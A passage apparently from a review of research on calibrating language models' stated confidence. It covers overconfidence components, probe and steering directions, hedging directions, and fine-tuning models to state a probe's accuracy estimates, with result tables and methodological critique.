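But the 38% is variance in what Gemma writes, and it may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75). The gap was wider in the smaller Gemma model that Cacioli later trained, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, against 0.701 for the spread of the probabilities for the answer's first token. The extra information in stated confidence could include how familiar the topic is, or how sure people usually sound about it. It could also be output consistency, which isn't the same as the probability of one particular wording.

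### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence when it is wrong. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they substituted the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They kept the cases where this preference fell sharply, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. Then they traced which components were responsible.

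Most of the preference for high ratings came from a small group of components in the middle and later layers. The researchers treated each model as a network of more than 500,000 connections. Removing the 3,000 most important ones, less than 0.6%, eliminated 74–79% of the preference.

They then steered the ten most important components away from high confidence and tested the models on all the questions, including those the models had answered correctly. The table shows results for the steering strength that gave the lowest ECE on each dataset.

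| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

These components clearly affect how high the ratings are, but it is less clear that altering them helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On MMLU, Qwen's Brier score after steering is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by writing "50%" every time, and Llama's is only just better. On PopQA, slightly weaker steering gave Llama a higher ECE (0.06) but a lower Brier score (0.15), so the setting with the best ECE had lost some of the separation between right and wrong answers. Rescaling the ratings afterwards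 with a standard formula, fitted on labelled answers, gave a lower ECE than steering in all four comparisons the paper reports. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods, and present the improvement as further evidence that these components cause the overconfidence.

A control experiment shows that the components respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true. For example, Qwen answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers replaced this with "politician" (correct), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (absurd). Across the dataset, all three kinds of substitute lowered the preference for high ratings by similar amounts, largely through the same components. We would expect this if the stated confidence is a report of output consistency.

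This conclusion is limited because the researchers chose questions on which the truth had lowered the model's confidence. When they analysed questions on which the truth had raised it, they found a different group of components, with no overlap in the top ten. Some other part of the model may therefore respond to the truth on some questions.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

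Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models are overconfident because they fail to use information they already have. They trained one probe to predict how often a model gets a question right in 50 attempts. They trained another to predict the confidence it states when asked only to rate its chances. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations along which its prediction rises. For two directions u and v, the overlap is

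cosine = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had only been through pre-training, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Both probes worked on new questions, explaining up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

In forecasting, too, probes have been better calibrated than stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model wrote. Lin and colleagues' probe on GPT-3 gave an early, tentative sign that a model's activations contain information about whether its answers are likely to be correct.

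Two signals can be related even if their directions are perpendicular. For example, if two activations usually rise and fall together and each probe reads only one of them, the probes' directions are perpendicular but their predictions still move together. The overlap also depends on how researchers estimate the directions. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activations for low values from those for high ones, the cosine reached 0.26. That is still a weak relationship, and when they compared ten directions at a time, the two signals were also about as far apart as random ones.

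When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of solving it. But the prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, so something about the combined instruction must change them before the model writes any reasoning.

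Steering along the confidence direction changed stated confidence in all three model families tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, using a direction taken from mathematics problems, steering one way lowered average confidence on trivia from 24% to 6%, and steering the other way raised it to 77%. Directions from pre-trained models also worked on the corresponding chat models, so ordinary post-training had left them at least partly in place.

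Miao and Ungar then linked the two signals. For each question, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success, then steered the model until it stated roughly that figure. On mathematics, this cut ECE from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B, from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. Each model therefore contains both a usable signal of its accuracy and a way to adjust the confidence it states. But Miao and Ungar linked the two with a probe trained on graded answers, so the result doesn't show that the model could make the connection itself.

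### A direction for hedging

The same approach works on hedges in ordinary answers. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a judge model score how unsure each answer sounded. They averaged the activations at the end of questions that drew uncertain-sounding answers, then subtracted the average for questions that drew confident-sounding ones. Adding this direction to the activations of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters made them sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction computed from TriviaQA questions also worked on NQ-Open and PopQA.

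The uncertainty expressed in answers was only loosely related to how much their meaning varied between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Ji and colleagues therefore steered the model to sound less certain when its samples disagreed. Averaged over the three datasets, this reduced confident wrong answers from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses.

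Most of that reduction came from refusals, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Giving fewer wrong answers of any kind accounts for 6.7 points of the drop, and hedging the remaining ones accounts for 3.4 points. Correct answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%.

Ji and colleagues found their hedging direction at the end of the question, before the model had written an answer, whereas the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found forms after the answer. A hedge and a requested confidence rating may therefore depend on different internal states. If so, training one might not improve the other. Comparing the two within one model would help settle this. The hedging direction may also contain more than tone, because it comes from comparing activations on two different sets of questions. The questions that lead to hedges are probably more obscure, and the difference in activations could partly reflect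 that.

### A new connection or a change of tone

If confidence training only shifts a model's tone, every stated confidence falls by about the same amount. This can improve ECE but not AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order when ranked by confidence. Training that connects the model's words to an existing signal about its answers can change that order.

| Test after training | Words connected to a signal | Tone shifted |
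|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | Rises towards the AUROC of a probe | Stays the same |
| Insert another question's activations after the answer | Changes stated confidence more than before training | Has about the same effect as before |
| New topic on which the model is usually right | Confidence rises if the signal does | Confidence stays too low |

Neither change would make a probe on the activations more accurate. If training did make the probe more accurate, the model would have gained new information about its answers.

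Of the results described earlier, the effect of CalibSFT on its own looks like a change in tone, whereas RLCR raised AUROC on new datasets, which a uniform shift in stated confidence can't do. Both results are based on what the models wrote.

### A model before and after confidence training

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared a model's activations before and after confidence training. They used the same reward as RLCR, written in a different form. On factual questions, training cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. At that accuracy, giving every answer the same confidence would yield a Brier score of 0.230 at best. The trained model did better than this, so its confidence helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

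Training changed the model's output probabilities almost entirely at the token where it writes its confidence rating, and hardly at all during its reasoning. Before training, the last layers favoured a high rating whether the answer was right or wrong. Afterwards, they favoured low ratings for many of the wrong answers.

The researchers also used a measure called CKA, which compares how two sets of activations arrange the same examples and equals 1 if the arrangements are identical. At the rating token, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened an existing structure.

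However, CKA can't distinguish a connection from a change in tone. It subtracts the average activation first, so adding the same vector to every example's activations leaves the score at exactly 1. The better separation of right and wrong answers is stronger evidence for a connection, though it doesn't identify the signal. Swapping activations between questions, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would be a more direct test if done both before and after training.

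Guo and colleagues separately trained the model to write a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six datasets. This training changed activations in the later layers much more than training the final rating did. A marker in the middle of reasoning resembles an ordinary hedge more than a final rating does, so teaching a model to hedge might also require larger changes. But hedging might require less change than the marker did, because the model has already learned how people use "I think" and had to learn the marker from scratch.

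Other kinds of training can also affect wording and internal confidence differently. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, changes internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive the wording is. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to track the overconfidence components they study through the stages of post-training.

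### Training a model to state what a probe reads

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tried to connect a model's hidden states to its stated confidence through training. They used graded trivia questions to fit a probe to Qwen3-14B's activations at the point between its reasoning and its answer. They then had the model answer more questions and replaced the confidence figures in its responses with the probe's estimates. Finally, they fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Qwen on the edited responses, so that it could state its confidence without the probe.

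| Average over three sets of factual questions not used in training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Original figures, rescaled afterwards | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned, confidence figures left unchanged | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned on measured accuracy | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's estimates | 0.11 | 0.78 |

Rescaling halved the ECE but left AUROC practically unchanged, as a change in tone would, while training on the probe's estimates improved both. Those estimates also worked better as training targets than accuracy measured over repeated samples, although measured accuracy was closer to the truth on the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues ranked the examples by the probe's estimates but assigned them the values from measured accuracy. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.145, so most of the advantage came from the ranking.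 They suggest that the model can learn this ranking because its activations already contain the information the ranking depends on. Measured accuracy also varies in ways that the activations don't reflect, and a model can only memorise that variation question by question.

The signal mainly reflects which questions the model can answer. When Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only 0.65. Using one averaged label for all answers to a question gave an ECE of 0.10, slightly better than labelling each answer separately. The fine-tuned model could therefore have learned to judge questions from their text. It also started from a different version of Qwen than the one the probe read. Its output shows that it learned to predict the probe's estimates, but not that its words now depend on the same activations.

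The probe also misses errors that the model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues found that a probe halfway through the network mostly tracked how consistent an answer would be, and Xi and colleagues' probe has a similar weakness. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, Xi and colleagues' probe gave that answer an average 0.67 chance of being right. Every other source of confidence they tested, including the fine-tuned models, gave between 0.65 and 0.89.
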